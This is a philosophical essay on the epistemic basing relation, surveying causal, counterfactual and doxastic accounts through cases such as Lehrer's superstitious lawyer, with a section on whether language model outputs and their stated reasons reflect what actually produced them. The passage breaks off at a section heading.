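# The epistemic basing relation and whether language model outputs can be based on reasons

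## Having a good reason and believing for that reason

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, the *basing relation* is the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. Philosophers need a name for it because people often have good evidence for a belief but hold it for some other reason. Ye gives an example in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*. Anna and Barry have both done exceptionally well in their papers and exams for the same epistemology course, so both have strong evidence that they will get an A, and both believe that they will. Anna believes it because of that evidence, but Barry believes it because he hopes it is true.

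Anna's belief seems better than Barry's because her confidence is connected to her marks, while his isn't connected to his. Neither the evidence nor the truth of the belief explains the difference, since her evidence is no stronger than his and both may well get their A.

Epistemologists describe this with two notions of justification, which Silva and Oliveira define in the usual way in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*. A person has *propositional justification* to believe a proposition p if and only if she has sufficient epistemic reasons to believe p, meaning, roughly, good enough reasons for thinking p true. She need not believe it. Someone who knows that Simon said he would be home, and that Simon is reliable, has propositional justification to believe that Simon is probably home even if she never thinks about it. *Doxastic justification* (from the Greek *doxa*,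 belief or opinion) requires that a person have propositional justification for p, that she believe p, and that her belief be appropriately connected to those sufficient reasons. Barry fails only the last condition. Most epistemologists say that the appropriate connection is basing.

Authors use different terms for the distinction. In 1978 Roderick Firth distinguished propositional from doxastic *warrant*, in 1979 Alvin Goldman distinguished *ex ante* from *ex post* justification, and many writers call a doxastically justified belief *well-founded*.

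Knowledge seems to depend on basing too. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri imagines two jurors who have the same good evidence from a trial that the defendant is guilty, which he is. Miss Knowit believes he is guilty because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Only Miss Knowit knows that he is guilty. Ye points out that inference also requires basing, since a person has inferred a conclusion from premises only if she holds the conclusion on the basis of those premises.

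### Kinds of reason

A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of doing or believing something. An *operative reason* is the reason for which a person in fact does or believes it, whether or not it is a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce obesity among children, which is a normative reason to introduce it. An honest minister may introduce it for that reason, which is then her operative reason too. A corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That is her operative reason, but it is not a normative reason for her, as minister, to introduce the tax.

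Writers on action usually call the reason that moves the minister a "motivating reason". Sylvan's *Epistemic Reasons II* instead uses T. M. Scanlon's term "operative", because it is controversial whether anyone is literally motivated to believe things.

Other facts explain what a person does or believes without being her reason for it. Bondy and Carter, in *Well-Founded Belief*, take the case of Jane, who brews coffee every morning. Caffeine is mildly addictive, which helps explain her habit, but she would not give that as a reason to make coffee. Her reasons are that it wakes her up, or that she likes it. Sylvan contrasts two believers. Bobby thinks that he will be reunited with an old friend, and his reason, though a terrible one, is that he read it in a fortune cookie. Jessie has some groundless beliefs caused by a brain lesion. The lesion is a reason *why* she has those beliefs, just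 as ice on the road is a reason why a car skidded, but it is not *her* reason for holding them.

Not every author distinguishes so firmly between Bobby and Jessie. In *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, Moore (2023) describes a juror who hears good evidence of a defendant's innocence but remains undecided, then makes up his mind when his horoscope tells him to see the best in people that day. Moore calls this "bad basing", a category that includes every belief whose source is something other than a justifying reason, whether that source is a horoscope or a malfunctioning brain. Grouping them is harmless if the only question is whether the belief is justified, since neither source justifies anything. But it obscures whether the person believes for a reason, as the juror does and Jessie does not. Moore himself quotes Ian Evans, another philosopher of the basing relation,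 who finds it strongly counter-intuitive that anyone could base a belief on a brain tumour or a cup of tea.

Barry's hope certainly explains his belief, but it is hard to say whether it is his operative reason. Ye denies that a person can base a belief on a wish that he himself regards as irrelevant to whether the belief is true. If that were possible, she argues, it should also be possible to base a belief on something one regards as evidence *against* it, and she can make no sense of that. On her view, unless Barry somehow takes his hoping to be a sign of a good grade, his hope is more like Jessie's lesion than Bobby's fortune cookie. Other philosophers count wishful thinking as a basis for belief, though a bad one. The juror with the horoscope is a clearer example for most purposes, because he plainly takes the horoscope to bear on the verdict.

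Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing an operative reason is. Some say that Anna's reason is a mental state, her belief that she did well. Others say that it is what she believes, the fact or proposition that she did well. False beliefs are a problem for the view that reasons are always facts. Othello kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity, but she has been faithful, so no such fact can be his reason. One could say instead that his reason was a false proposition, or that he had only an apparent reason. More important here, both sides agree that, as Sylvan notes, a person who has a reason is always in some further mental state that goes with it. Anna could not believe for the reason that her marks were high if nothing in her mind represented her marks.

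### Bad reasons, misused reasons and no reasons

Bobby and the juror both believe for reasons, but those reasons don't justify their beliefs, so basing a belief on a reason is not enough to justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives the common view that basing a belief on a reason is necessary but not sufficient for the belief to be justified. (Accounts of basing disagree about whether the reason must cause the belief.) Turri argues that basing a belief on a good reason is not sufficient either.

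He returns to the trial of Mr Mansour with two more jurors. Both know that Mansour had a motive, that he had threatened the victim before, that several eyewitnesses place him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. Miss Proper reasons that these four facts make his guilt overwhelmingly likely, and concludes that he is guilty. Miss Improper reaches the same verdict from the same facts, but she reasons that they make his guilt overwhelmingly likely *according to the tea leaves*. She bases her belief on good reasons, but it is not justified, because she relies on the tea leaves to get from those reasons to the verdict.

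Turri's next case addresses the possible reply that Miss Improper goes wrong only by adding a bad reason to her good ones. Mr Ponens and Mr Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. From these two premises alone, both conclude that the Spurs will win. Ponens uses the rule that "if p then q" and "p" together yield "q". Lacy uses a rule on which any two statements yield any third. Lacy knows his premises and his conclusion follows from them, but his rule would have let him conclude anything, and nobody would call his belief justified. Silva and Oliveira add that most people believe many things partly for bad reasons, so few beliefs would be justified if justification ruled out bad reasons entirely. They therefore state the condition as *proper* basing and leave open what makes basing proper. It may depend partly on what else the believer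 has evidence for, since Miss Improper no longer seems to go wrong if she has ample evidence that tea leaves are trustworthy.

Turri proposes explaining propositional justification in terms of doxastic justification, rather than explaining doxastic justification as propositional justification plus basing. On this view, a person has propositional justification for p because she has at least one way of coming to believe p that would make the belief doxastically justified. Miss Improper therefore has propositional justification for the verdict because she is as capable of sound reasoning as the next juror, although she did not use that capacity on this occasion. As Ye observes, the proposal still needs an account of basing, because it explains propositional justification by what would happen if the person believed p on the basis of her reasons.

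Some philosophers hold that a belief can be justified without resting on any reason. The best-known view that allows this is reliabilism. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, states its simplest version: a belief is justified if and only if a reliable belief-forming process produced it, where a process is reliable if it tends to yield true beliefs rather than false ones. The main rival, evidentialism, ties justification to the believer's evidence. If vision is reliable, a reliabilist can say that the belief that there is a dog outside the window is justified without asking whether the believer has a reason for it. Bondy and Carter note that some reliable processes may take no reasons as inputs. Turri, who is not defending reliabilism, thinks it highly implausible that anyone needs a reason to be justified in believing that she exists. Silva and Oliveira mention proprioception,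 the sense by which people know where their limbs are. Proprioceptive beliefs look like knowledge, but it is hard to say what they would be based on. If they are knowledge and have no basis, then either doxastic justification does not always require a basis or knowledge does not always require doxastic justification.

The examples are open to dispute. Sylvan warns against inferring "my belief has no basis" from "I just see that it is a square". The belief may feel immediate only because no conscious reasoning led to it, and its basis may be the way the thing looks. Still, some beliefs might be justified without a basis, so the common view should be qualified to say that basing is necessary for being justified *by reasons*, which may not be the only way of being justified. Reliability and basing also need separate arguments, because showing that a source is nearly always right does not show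 that it relies on reasons.

### Having a reason and being able to give it

If someone asked Barry why he expects an A, he could point to his marks. They would support his belief, but the answer would be misleading because they had played no part in the belief until then. A *stated reason* is the reason someone gives when explaining a belief or claim, and it may or may not be the operative one.

Philosophers have not always separated having a good reason from believing for that reason. Stephen Toulmin wrote in 1976 that a belief is well-founded if and only if the believer can produce good reasons for it. In 1965, Keith Lehrer explained "not based on certain evidence" as meaning that the person would not appeal to that evidence to justify the belief. Bondy and Carter report that most epistemologists now reject this approach, largely for reasons Keith Korcz gave in 2000, though some, including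 Bondy and Carter themselves, have pushed back a little. A person may hold a belief for good reasons but be unable to produce them because she lacks the concepts to put them into words, or is nervous and forgets them when asked. A person who believes something for bad reasons may also, under pressure, look for and find good reasons that had been available all along. She may believe for those reasons from then on, but it does not follow that she did so before.

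People can also be sincerely wrong about why they believe something. In 2010, Jonathan Schaffer imagined a "debasing demon" that makes its victim believe, from a blind guess, that he has hands, while leaving him with the impression that he relied on the evidence of his eyes. The belief is true and the victim has evidence for it, but if asked for his reason, he would sincerely cite that evidence and be wrong.

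### How a language model produces a claim

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text that reads like this kind of answer, with a claim and often a reason for it.

Software first cuts the input into *tokens*, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks, from a fixed vocabulary that commonly runs to tens of thousands of entries or more. It turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In the design that most models use, the transformer, each layer does two kinds of work: an operation called attention brings information from earlier tokens to bear on later ones, and a further operation reworks the list at each position by itself. The temporary numbers that the model computes along the way are its *activations*. At the end of the stack comes a score for every token in the vocabulary,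 and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

P(token i | text so far) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token whose score is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token. A paragraph takes a hundred or more rounds.

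The layers process their input according to the *weights*, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. In the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual tokens more probable. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. The weights ordinarily stay the same when people use the finished model, but the *context* changes from one conversation to the next. The context is the text the model works from: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents or search results, and anything the model has already written in reply.

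A fact can influence a language model's answer through the model's weights or through its context. Training on texts that mention Paris as the capital of France changed the weights, but the model no longer has access to those texts when it answers. The fact that a student called Anna scored 94 in her exam may not be in the weights, in which case it can affect the answer only if someone types it into the context.

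Many models now write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning that comes before the final answer. The model's earlier words are part of its context, so the reasoning can affect the answer, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that it does. The answer may depend on each line of the reasoning, or on a remark in the user's question that doesn't appear in the reasoning.

A model's *claim* is an output that reads as an assertion, such as "Anna will get an A". A person who says this sincerely expresses a belief, but an actor who says it on stage does not. Calling the output a claim leaves open whether the model is like the sincere speaker, the actor or neither.

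### Three questions about a model's claim

Suppose a user gives a model Anna's marks and the grading rules of her course, adds that Anna is desperately hoping for an A, and asks what grade she will get. The model answers that she will get an A, and explains that her marks are well above the threshold. The answer is correct, and the context contains good reasons for it. To ask whether the answer is based on those reasons is to ask three separate questions.

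The basing relation holds between a reason and a belief, and having a reason also requires a mental state. If a language model has neither beliefs nor anything close enough to them, nothing in it can be based on a reason, however good its answers are.

The model's answer may have been determined by the marks or by the remark about Anna's hopes. If it was the remark, the model made a mistake similar to Barry's. An experimenter can investigate this without first settling whether models have beliefs, by lowering the marks, leaving the remark about her hopes unchanged, and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, the marks made a difference. But Jessie's lesion also made a difference to her beliefs, so a further argument would have to show that the marks worked as a reason and not merely as a cause.

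The reasons that the model states may not be the ones that determined its claim. The sentence about the threshold is more output, produced after the claim by the same token-by-token process. The model might have written that sentence even if the remark about hope had determined the claim. It might also have relied on the marks and then given a muddled explanation, or none, like the nervous believer who forgets her reasons when someone asks for them.

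## Must a reason cause the belief? 1971 to 2000

The contrast between Anna and Barry suggests a simple account of basing. Anna's marks made her expect an A, while Barry's marks had no effect on what he expected. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes an account on which a person bases a belief on a reason exactly when that reason helps to cause or sustain the belief. A sustaining cause keeps a belief in place, whatever first produced it. If Barry looked at his marks again and came to rely on them, they would sustain a belief that his hope had started.

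Defenders of the causal account require the reason to cause the belief in a suitable way. Otherwise the account would include deviant causal chains, in which a reason causes a belief but the person does not hold the belief for that reason.

Ordinary examples cannot show whether the causal account is right. Bondy and Carter's *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference* describes Sam, who has seen a reliable forecast that gives a 95% chance of rain. In one version, she doesn't trust forecasts and believes it will rain only because she woke up feeling sure of it. In the other, she trusts the forecast and believes it will rain because of it. She bases her belief on the forecast only in the second version, as the causal account implies. But its main rival, the *doxastic* account, implies the same. On that account, a belief is based on a reason if the believer has a meta-belief that the reason is a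 good one for the belief. The accounts agree because people normally come to believe what they think their evidence supports. To choose between them, philosophers needed a case in which someone sees that a reason is good but the reason has no effect on the belief. Keith Lehrer supplied one in 1971, as an objection to a causal account that Gilbert Harman had published the year before.

### The superstitious lawyer

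Someone has committed eight gruesome murders. All the available evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed seven of them, and everyone believes that he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and when a reading indicates that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, he believes it. He then rechecks the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning which shows that his client is innocent of it. He follows the reasoning and accepts that it shows this.

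Lehrer adds that the reasoning has no influence on whether the lawyer believes his client is innocent. The murders were so horrible that the lawyer, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that the police have found the killer of all eight victims. The reasoning doesn't convince him enough to overcome that desire, but his faith in the cards does overcome it. The cards caused his belief and sustain it. Without them, he would think his client guilty despite the proof.

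Lehrer held that the reasoning nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge that his client is innocent. If so, the case is a problem for the causal account. Knowledge seems to require basing a belief on a good reason, and the lawyer's only good reason is the line of reasoning, since tarot cards are not evidence of who committed a murder. He must therefore base his belief on the reasoning, although it neither caused the belief nor sustains it.

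Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, found the example unconvincing. He wrote in a footnote, quoted by Korcz (1997) in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, that insofar as he clearly imagines the lawyer fixing his belief solely because of the cards, it seems wrong to say that the lawyer knows his client is innocent, or even justifiably believes it. On this view the lawyer is no better off than Barry. Unlike Barry, he has studied his evidence, but he doesn't hold his belief because of it either.

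Goldman did not elaborate, but in 1983 Robert Audi gave three reasons for the same verdict. If the cards had pointed to guilt, the lawyer would have had a false belief. Because he trusted the cards, he would have believed his client was innocent even if the client had been guilty. He would also have believed other falsehoods about the crime, such as that the client's wife did it, if the cards had pointed to them. Audi argued that a belief justified by good evidence should not be true merely by luck.

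Korcz replies that all three points depend on the cards being unreliable, which Lehrer's example does not require. Suppose the cards are always right and the lawyer knows it. The reasoning can then add to a justification he already has. Korcz thinks that even if it adds nothing, the lawyer's sincere recognition that it supports his belief indicates that he bases his belief on it. This answers Audi's points but also weakens Lehrer's argument. Lehrer inferred that the lawyer relied on the reasoning because nothing else could have justified his belief, but cards he knows to be reliable can justify it. The claim that he relies on the reasoning is then supported only by the intuition that recognising a good reason for a belief is enough to base the belief on it, and the causal theorist does not share that intuition.

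Audi also charged that the lawyer is merely rationalising, finding respectable support for something he believes on other grounds. Korcz answers that the lawyer could be but need not be, because he has no doubts about the reasoning and is perfectly satisfied with the cards, so he is not looking for a substitute for them.

Part of the difficulty is that the lawyer's state of mind is hard to imagine. Someone who accepts that an argument proves his client's innocence ordinarily believes in that innocence because of the argument. Readers who credit the lawyer with knowledge may be imagining that the argument has at least partly convinced him, in which case it does help to sustain his belief.

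Bondy and Carter offer a simpler version to avoid such distractions. A lawyer works for a cabal of brain scientists. She has good evidence that her client is innocent, and she recognises by careful reasoning that it is good. But the scientists have made it impossible for any evidence about her client to affect whether she believes him innocent. She would make the evidence effective if she could. Bondy and Carter think that she has clearly inferred her client's innocence from the evidence, that inferring a conclusion from premises is enough for basing it on them, and that her belief is justified. They challenge causal theorists to explain why a reason's lack of effect should matter when the person has made a normal inference from it. They do not insist that Lehrer's lawyer has knowledge, since he could easily have drawn a different card and ended up with a false belief. That concession addresses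 only part of Goldman's footnote, which also denied that the lawyer's belief is justified.

The causal theorist can reply that although the lawyer has worked out that her evidence supports her client's innocence, it does not follow that she believes he is innocent *because* of that evidence. The scientists have made sure that the evidence makes no difference to whether she believes he is innocent. If a normal inference is one in which accepting the premises helps to produce or sustain belief in the conclusion, she has not made one.

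### Reasons that would have caused the belief

In work published between 1979 and 1985, Marshall Swain tried to agree with Lehrer about the lawyer without giving up the idea that basing is causal. He proposed that a person can base a belief on a reason that did not cause it if the reason would have caused it in the right circumstances.

He calls such a reason a *pseudo-overdeterminant*. Several causes genuinely overdetermine an effect when each is enough to produce it. In Korcz's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a table has four legs at its corners and a fifth in the middle, and either the four corner legs or the middle one alone would keep it upright. A pseudo-overdeterminant is more like a middle leg slightly too short to touch the floor. It holds nothing up, but if the corner legs were gone and the table were still standing, the middle leg would be holding it up.

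Swain's definition, slightly condensed, concerns two events c and e that both occurred. For his purposes, c is a person's having a certain reason and e is her having a certain belief. Then c is a pseudo-overdeterminant of e if and only if:

1. c neither caused e nor genuinely overdetermined it; and
2. there is a set of events D = {d₁, …, dₙ}, all of which occurred, such that
   - (a) every dᵢ helped to cause e, and
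   - (b) if none of the events in D had happened, but c and e had occurred anyway, c would have caused e.

In symbols, clause (b) is

(¬d₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬dₙ ∧ c ∧ e) □→ (c causes e)

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and □→ means "if the first had been so, the second would have been so". To evaluate the clause, one imagines a situation in which the actual causes are missing and the person's other beliefs and reasons are as close as possible to what they actually are.

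On Swain's account, a belief is based on a reason if having the reason causes the belief or is a pseudo-overdeterminant of it. Swain also counts reasons further back in a chain. If one reason stands in either relation to a second, and the second stands in either relation to the belief, the belief is based on both. Reasons can be beliefs, perceptions, or sensations such as hunger.

In the lawyer's case, d is his belief about what the cards show, c is his acceptance of the line of reasoning, and e is his belief that his client is innocent. Suppose c and e had occurred without d. The lawyer would then have had no desire to believe his client guilty, because without the cards to counter it, that desire would have prevented him from believing in his client's innocence. Since the desire is all that stops the reasoning from causing the belief, the reasoning would have caused it. So the reasoning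 is a pseudo-overdeterminant, and the lawyer bases his belief on it, as Lehrer said.

This result depends entirely on the stipulation that the belief "had occurred anyway". Without the cards, the lawyer would have believed that his client was guilty. Swain instead supposes that the lawyer had believed in his client's innocence without the cards, and asks what would then have been responsible for that belief. Korcz illustrates the difference with a person who, without the actual cause of her belief, would have stepped in front of a bus and never formed the belief. Her other reason can still be a pseudo-overdeterminant of it.

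Jonathan Kvanvig objected in 1985 that something other than the reasoning might replace the cards as the cause of the lawyer's belief. Suppose a fortune-teller also told the lawyer that his client is innocent, and her word would have caused his belief if he had not read the cards. The reasoning then no longer passes Swain's test, though the lawyer's relation to it seems unchanged. Korcz accepts Kvanvig's suggested repair, which is to suppose that the fortune-teller's influence is absent too. Kvanvig then supposed that, if the lawyer had not read the cards, he would have read and believed a tabloid story about his client's innocence. Korcz thinks this objection misreads Swain, because the test holds the lawyer's present beliefs and reasons fixed as far as possible, and he has not read any such story.

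A more troublesome objection comes from Tolliver (1982), in *Basing Beliefs on Reasons*. A physics student knows that she can calculate a pendulum's period, the time it takes to complete a swing, from its length, and its length from its period. For small swings, the formula is

T = 2π√(L/g)

where T is the period, L the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. She measures a pendulum, finds that it is one metre long, and works out that its period is about two seconds. Clearly, she bases her belief about the period on her belief about the length, and not the other way round.

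Swain's test gives a different result. The measurement actually caused her belief about the length. Suppose she had not made it, but had still believed that the pendulum was one metre long and that its period was two seconds. According to Tolliver, her belief about the period would then have caused her belief about the length, since she also believes that any pendulum with that period has that length. Her belief about the period is therefore a pseudo-overdeterminant of her belief about the length, and Swain must say that she bases each belief on the other.

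Swain's defenders could reply by restricting the changes that the test permits. The student would have to make a new inference to get from the period to the length. If the test ruled out new inferences, her belief about the period would no longer count as a basis for her belief about the length. The restriction is not arbitrary, because the lawyer's case needs no new inference. He has already followed the reasoning to his client's innocence, and only his desire has to change.

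But it is hard to find a restriction that handles another of Korcz's cases, the doubtful lawyer. She rejects the line of reasoning, which depends on her client's having been unable to get the eighth murder weapon. The cards convince her that he is innocent solely because of his character, so she dismisses the evidence about the weapon and supposes that he did get it. She obviously does not base her belief on reasoning that she rejects. Yet the cards made her doubt the reasoning, and without them she would have had no such doubts and the reasoning would have caused her belief. Swain's account therefore implies that she bases her belief on it.

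Swain could require the test to keep her doubts fixed. But the doubts would then have either no cause or a new cause that she does not actually have, and Korcz argues that either would be a larger departure from her actual state of mind than letting the doubts disappear. He suspects that any new rule about what to keep fixed would face a new version of the case. Which imagined situation is closer to the actual one is a matter of judgment, so this does not refute every possible counterfactual account. Still, Swain's definition leaves out the obvious difference between the two lawyers, which is that Lehrer's accepts the reasoning and the doubtful one does not.

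### Believing that a reason is a good one

Tolliver's own account makes this acceptance central. On his view, a person S bases her belief that b on a reason r at a time t if and only if:

1. at t, S believes b and S believes r;
2. at t, S believes that the truth of r is evidence for the truth of b; and
3. where h is S's estimate at t of how likely b is, if S had come to believe r for the first time at t, she would have become more confident that the likelihood of b is at least h.

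The meta-belief in condition 2 connects the reason to the belief. Nothing in the definition requires r to cause the belief that b, so the lawyer can base his belief on the reasoning even if it has no effect on that belief. He believes that the reasoning is evidence of his client's innocence, which satisfies condition 2. He also satisfies condition 3 if discovering the reasoning would make him surer that innocence is at least as likely as he takes it to be. (If his "absolute faith" in the cards means that he is already completely certain of this, discovering the reasoning could not make him any surer, and he would fail the condition.)

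Condition 3 is meant to get the direction of basing right in the pendulum case. Suppose the student thinks it 95% likely that the period is two seconds. Learning the length for the first time would make her more confident that 95% is not too high. But Tolliver says that coming to believe the period is two seconds would not make her more confident about the length, since she needed the length to calculate the period.

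Young children seem to be a counterexample to any account of this kind. A child may believe one thing on the basis of another without having the concept of evidence, so she cannot believe that one is evidence for the other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Korcz suggests that the account could require only a direct awareness that the reason supports the belief, which the child need not be able to put into words. People can be aware of being thirsty in this way before they think "I'm thirsty". Bondy and Carter reply instead that children ask and answer "why" questions from a very young age, so they have at least a rough idea of a good reason. They add that it is not clear whether children too young to have even that idea can draw inferences. Korcz's reply seems better, since it allows that children can believe for reasons before they can talk about them. But its defenders still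 have to explain how being aware that a reason supports a belief differs from merely being disposed to move from the reason to the belief.

Even in adults, the right meta-belief does not guarantee basing. Korcz imagines Ezekiel, who belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader, Exidor, tells him. Exidor tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for all his other beliefs, and Ezekiel agrees. He now has this meta-belief about all his other beliefs, including his belief that he had eggs for breakfast, but it would be very odd to conclude that he bases that belief on his belief in God. Tolliver's third condition does not seem to rule out this case, because someone who had accepted Exidor's teaching and then came to believe in God would become more confident of all their other beliefs.

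Silva and Oliveira call meta-beliefs like Ezekiel's "deviant" and compare the problem they raise to the one that deviant causal chains raise for causal accounts. A defender of meta-beliefs can reply that only some of them establish basing, but then has to say which. Excluding Ezekiel's because it comes from Exidor and not from any thought about God or eggs makes the account depend on causes again.

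People also seem to base beliefs on reasons they are unaware of, and they can hardly believe that such reasons are good ones. Korcz imagines a bar that shows its customers subliminal messages saying that it sells hot pretzels. A customer who reliably responds to such messages might know that the bar sells them without being aware of what made her believe it. Defenders of meta-beliefs can deny that the message is her reason. Audi, whose 1986 account requires both a suitable cause and a meta-belief, distinguished beliefs that a reason *guides* from beliefs that are merely its effects. He said that someone who cannot connect a reason to her belief believes "because of, but not for, a reason". On that view, the subliminal message, like Jessie's brain lesion, causes a belief without being the reason for which it is held.

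This reply works less well for Wiley, another of Korcz's characters. Wiley has read so much about roadrunners and seen so many pictures of them that his head is full of their images. Driving through the desert, he sees a blur cross the road. He has learned that a small blur crossing the road in this desert is probably a roadrunner, and on that basis he believes he saw one. But he is convinced that he saw the bird clearly, and if asked for his reason, he would cite a clear view that he never had. His real reasons are good and led him to the right belief, so it is hard to call them mere causes just because he is wrong about what his reasons are.

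In another example, Korcz supposes that he comes to believe Pepsi is good because its advertisements are clever. If he formed the meta-belief that clever advertisements show that a drink is good, he would see at once that it was ridiculous and stop relying on them. Until then, he would happily mention the advertisements to anyone who asked why he thinks Pepsi is good.

Korcz argues that causal accounts can explain what Audi meant by guidance without adding a meta-belief. When a person's belief that a mug is blue causes her to form another belief, which belief she forms depends on the content of the first, on what else she believes about mugs and colours, and on how she reasons. If many beliefs and habits of reasoning act together in this way, a reason can guide a belief even if the person has no view about whether it is a good reason.

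### Korcz's two routes

If Lehrer was right about the lawyer, a reason can be the basis of a belief without causing it. Wiley's case suggests that a reason can also be the basis without a meta-belief. Korcz accepted both conclusions, and in 2000 he published a *causal-doxastic* account on which either a cause or a meta-belief can be enough, provided the person still has the reason.

On the causal route, the reason must cause, overdetermine or sustain the belief by an *internal cause*, and the person must not have rejected the reason. A cause is internal if every link in the chain from reason to belief is itself a belief, a perception or sensation that serves as a reason, or an inference. Korcz means this restriction to exclude deviant causal chains, which seem to pass through events outside the person's thinking. He acknowledges in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the restriction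 does not fully solve the problem, because it is hard to specify exactly which events are internal in the right way.

To reject a reason is to come to believe that it is no longer a good reason for the belief, without also believing the contrary. Korcz supposes that he once believed Pablo Neruda was a great poet because he thought that all great poets are revolutionaries and that Neruda was a revolutionary. He later notices that the inference is invalid, since there could be revolutionaries who are not great poets. By then he also believes that every winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature is a great poet and that Neruda won it. He still believes his original premises and that Neruda was a great poet, but he no longer bases that belief on those premises.

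On the doxastic route, the reason r need not cause the belief that p. The person must believe or be directly aware that r is a good reason to believe p, and she must have no contrary meta-belief or awareness. Both r and her belief that p must also be internal causes of the meta-belief.

Lehrer's lawyer plausibly meets these conditions. He thinks the reasoning is a good reason to believe his client innocent, and he thinks so because he has followed the reasoning and already believes in his client's innocence. Without that belief, his desire would have interfered. Ezekiel does not meet the conditions, because his meta-belief came from Exidor's say-so and not from his belief in God together with his belief about breakfast. So even here Korcz keeps a causal requirement, but he moves it from the belief to the meta-belief.

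On Korcz's account, nobody can base a belief on a reason that she has forgotten, whereas Swain allowed a belief to be based on a reason that the person used to have. Most people cannot remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia. If they are still justified in believing it, they must have some other reason, perhaps that they feel sure and that such feelings have proved reliable in the past. The doxastic route also conflicts with reliabilism, since it allows the lawyer's belief to be justified even though his faith in tarot cards produced it.

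The most common objection to accounts like this, which Korcz himself anticipated in 1997, is that joining the two routes with an "or" is *ad hoc*, a way to get the right answers about particular examples. Basing is presumably one relation, so an account of it should say what a belief caused by a reason has in common with a belief that the person merely judges the reason to support.

Korcz replies that in both cases the person has taken proper account of how the reason bears on the belief. People sometimes do this when a reason simply causes a belief, as when someone sees rain and believes that it is raining, and sometimes by stopping to consider whether a reason is a good one. The ability to evaluate one's own beliefs is often thought to distinguish human thinking from that of many other animals, and Korcz finds it implausible that an account of believing for reasons should leave it out.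 He objects that causal theories make such reflection superfluous.

That answer gives the two routes a common purpose. But a causal theorist need not treat reflection as superfluous, because reflection usually changes or strengthens beliefs, and when it does, it is among their causes. The theorist denies only that reflection is enough for basing when it has no effect on the belief. Korcz's reply therefore depends on the claim that the lawyer bases his belief on reasoning that does nothing to sustain it. Anyone who agrees with Goldman about the lawyer can keep the causal route and drop the doxastic one, but still needs a better criterion than "internal" for which causes count.

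## Which causes make a reason the basis of a belief? 1989 to 2026

In 1993 Alvin Plantinga gave what became the standard example of a deviant causal chain. A man (Al, in Turri's *Believing For a Reason*) is drinking tea when he suddenly sees Sylvia. He forms the belief that he sees her, gets rattled and drops his cup. The tea scalds his leg, and he then believes that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia is one of the causes of his belief that his leg hurts, but it is clearly not his reason for it, since his reason is the pain.

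An account of basing has to exclude the Sylvia case while still allowing a belief to be based on pain, and the simplest restrictions don't do both. Requiring a reason to cause a belief with nothing in between excludes Sylvia, but it may also exclude the pain, because Turri points out that electrical and chemical events may always come between a sensation and a belief. A weaker restriction requires only that no other mental state come between. Turri objects with the example of Wilt, whose malfunctioning neurons make his belief that the lettuce has wilted directly cause a belief that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. No mental state intervenes, but the belief about the lettuce is not his reason for the belief about the Patriots. Korcz requires every link in the causal chain to be a belief, an experience or an inference. Ye notes a similar difficulty with this requirement, since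 ordinary inferences also pass through purely physical events in the brain.

### Being aware of the support

Paul Moser proposed in 1989 that the believer must also see what the reason has to do with the belief. On his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a person bases his belief that p on a justifying reason q if and only if two things sustain that belief in a nondeviant manner:

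1. his believing q; and
2. his connecting q with p.

For Moser, a person connects p and q only if he has at some time been directly aware of q's supporting p. That awareness must also dispose him, in a nondeviant way, to think of q if he attends only to his evidence for p. Moser gives a parallel definition for reasons that are experiences rather than beliefs.

Al's belief that he sees Sylvia meets neither condition. If he realised that the woman was a stranger, his leg would still hurt and he would still believe that it did, so the belief about Sylvia does not sustain the belief about his leg. He has also never been aware of her presence as evidence about his leg. The pain does sustain his belief that his leg hurts, and he can hardly miss its bearing on that belief.

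But Moser's definition needs the word "nondeviant" to exclude some other cases. Ye imagines a man who thinks that the room is hot and that this supports the conclusion that he is perspiring. These two thoughts excite him, which makes him perspire, and he then believes that he is perspiring. He has the reason, he sees that it supports the conclusion, and both thoughts helped to cause his belief. If they keep him excited, they also sustain the belief. Still, he believes it because he can feel the sweat. Moser can exclude the case only by calling it deviant, and McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, complains that this acknowledges the problem without making progress on it.

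Korcz objects that Moser's definition excludes too much. Suppose someone believes that the sun has spots because she read it in an astronomy textbook. She notices only later that she had been relying on the textbook's reliability all along. On Moser's definition, the textbook's reliability was not part of the basis for her belief until she noticed this. A defender of Moser could reply that it was a background assumption and not one of her reasons, but would then need a way to distinguish the two.

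### Habits of thought

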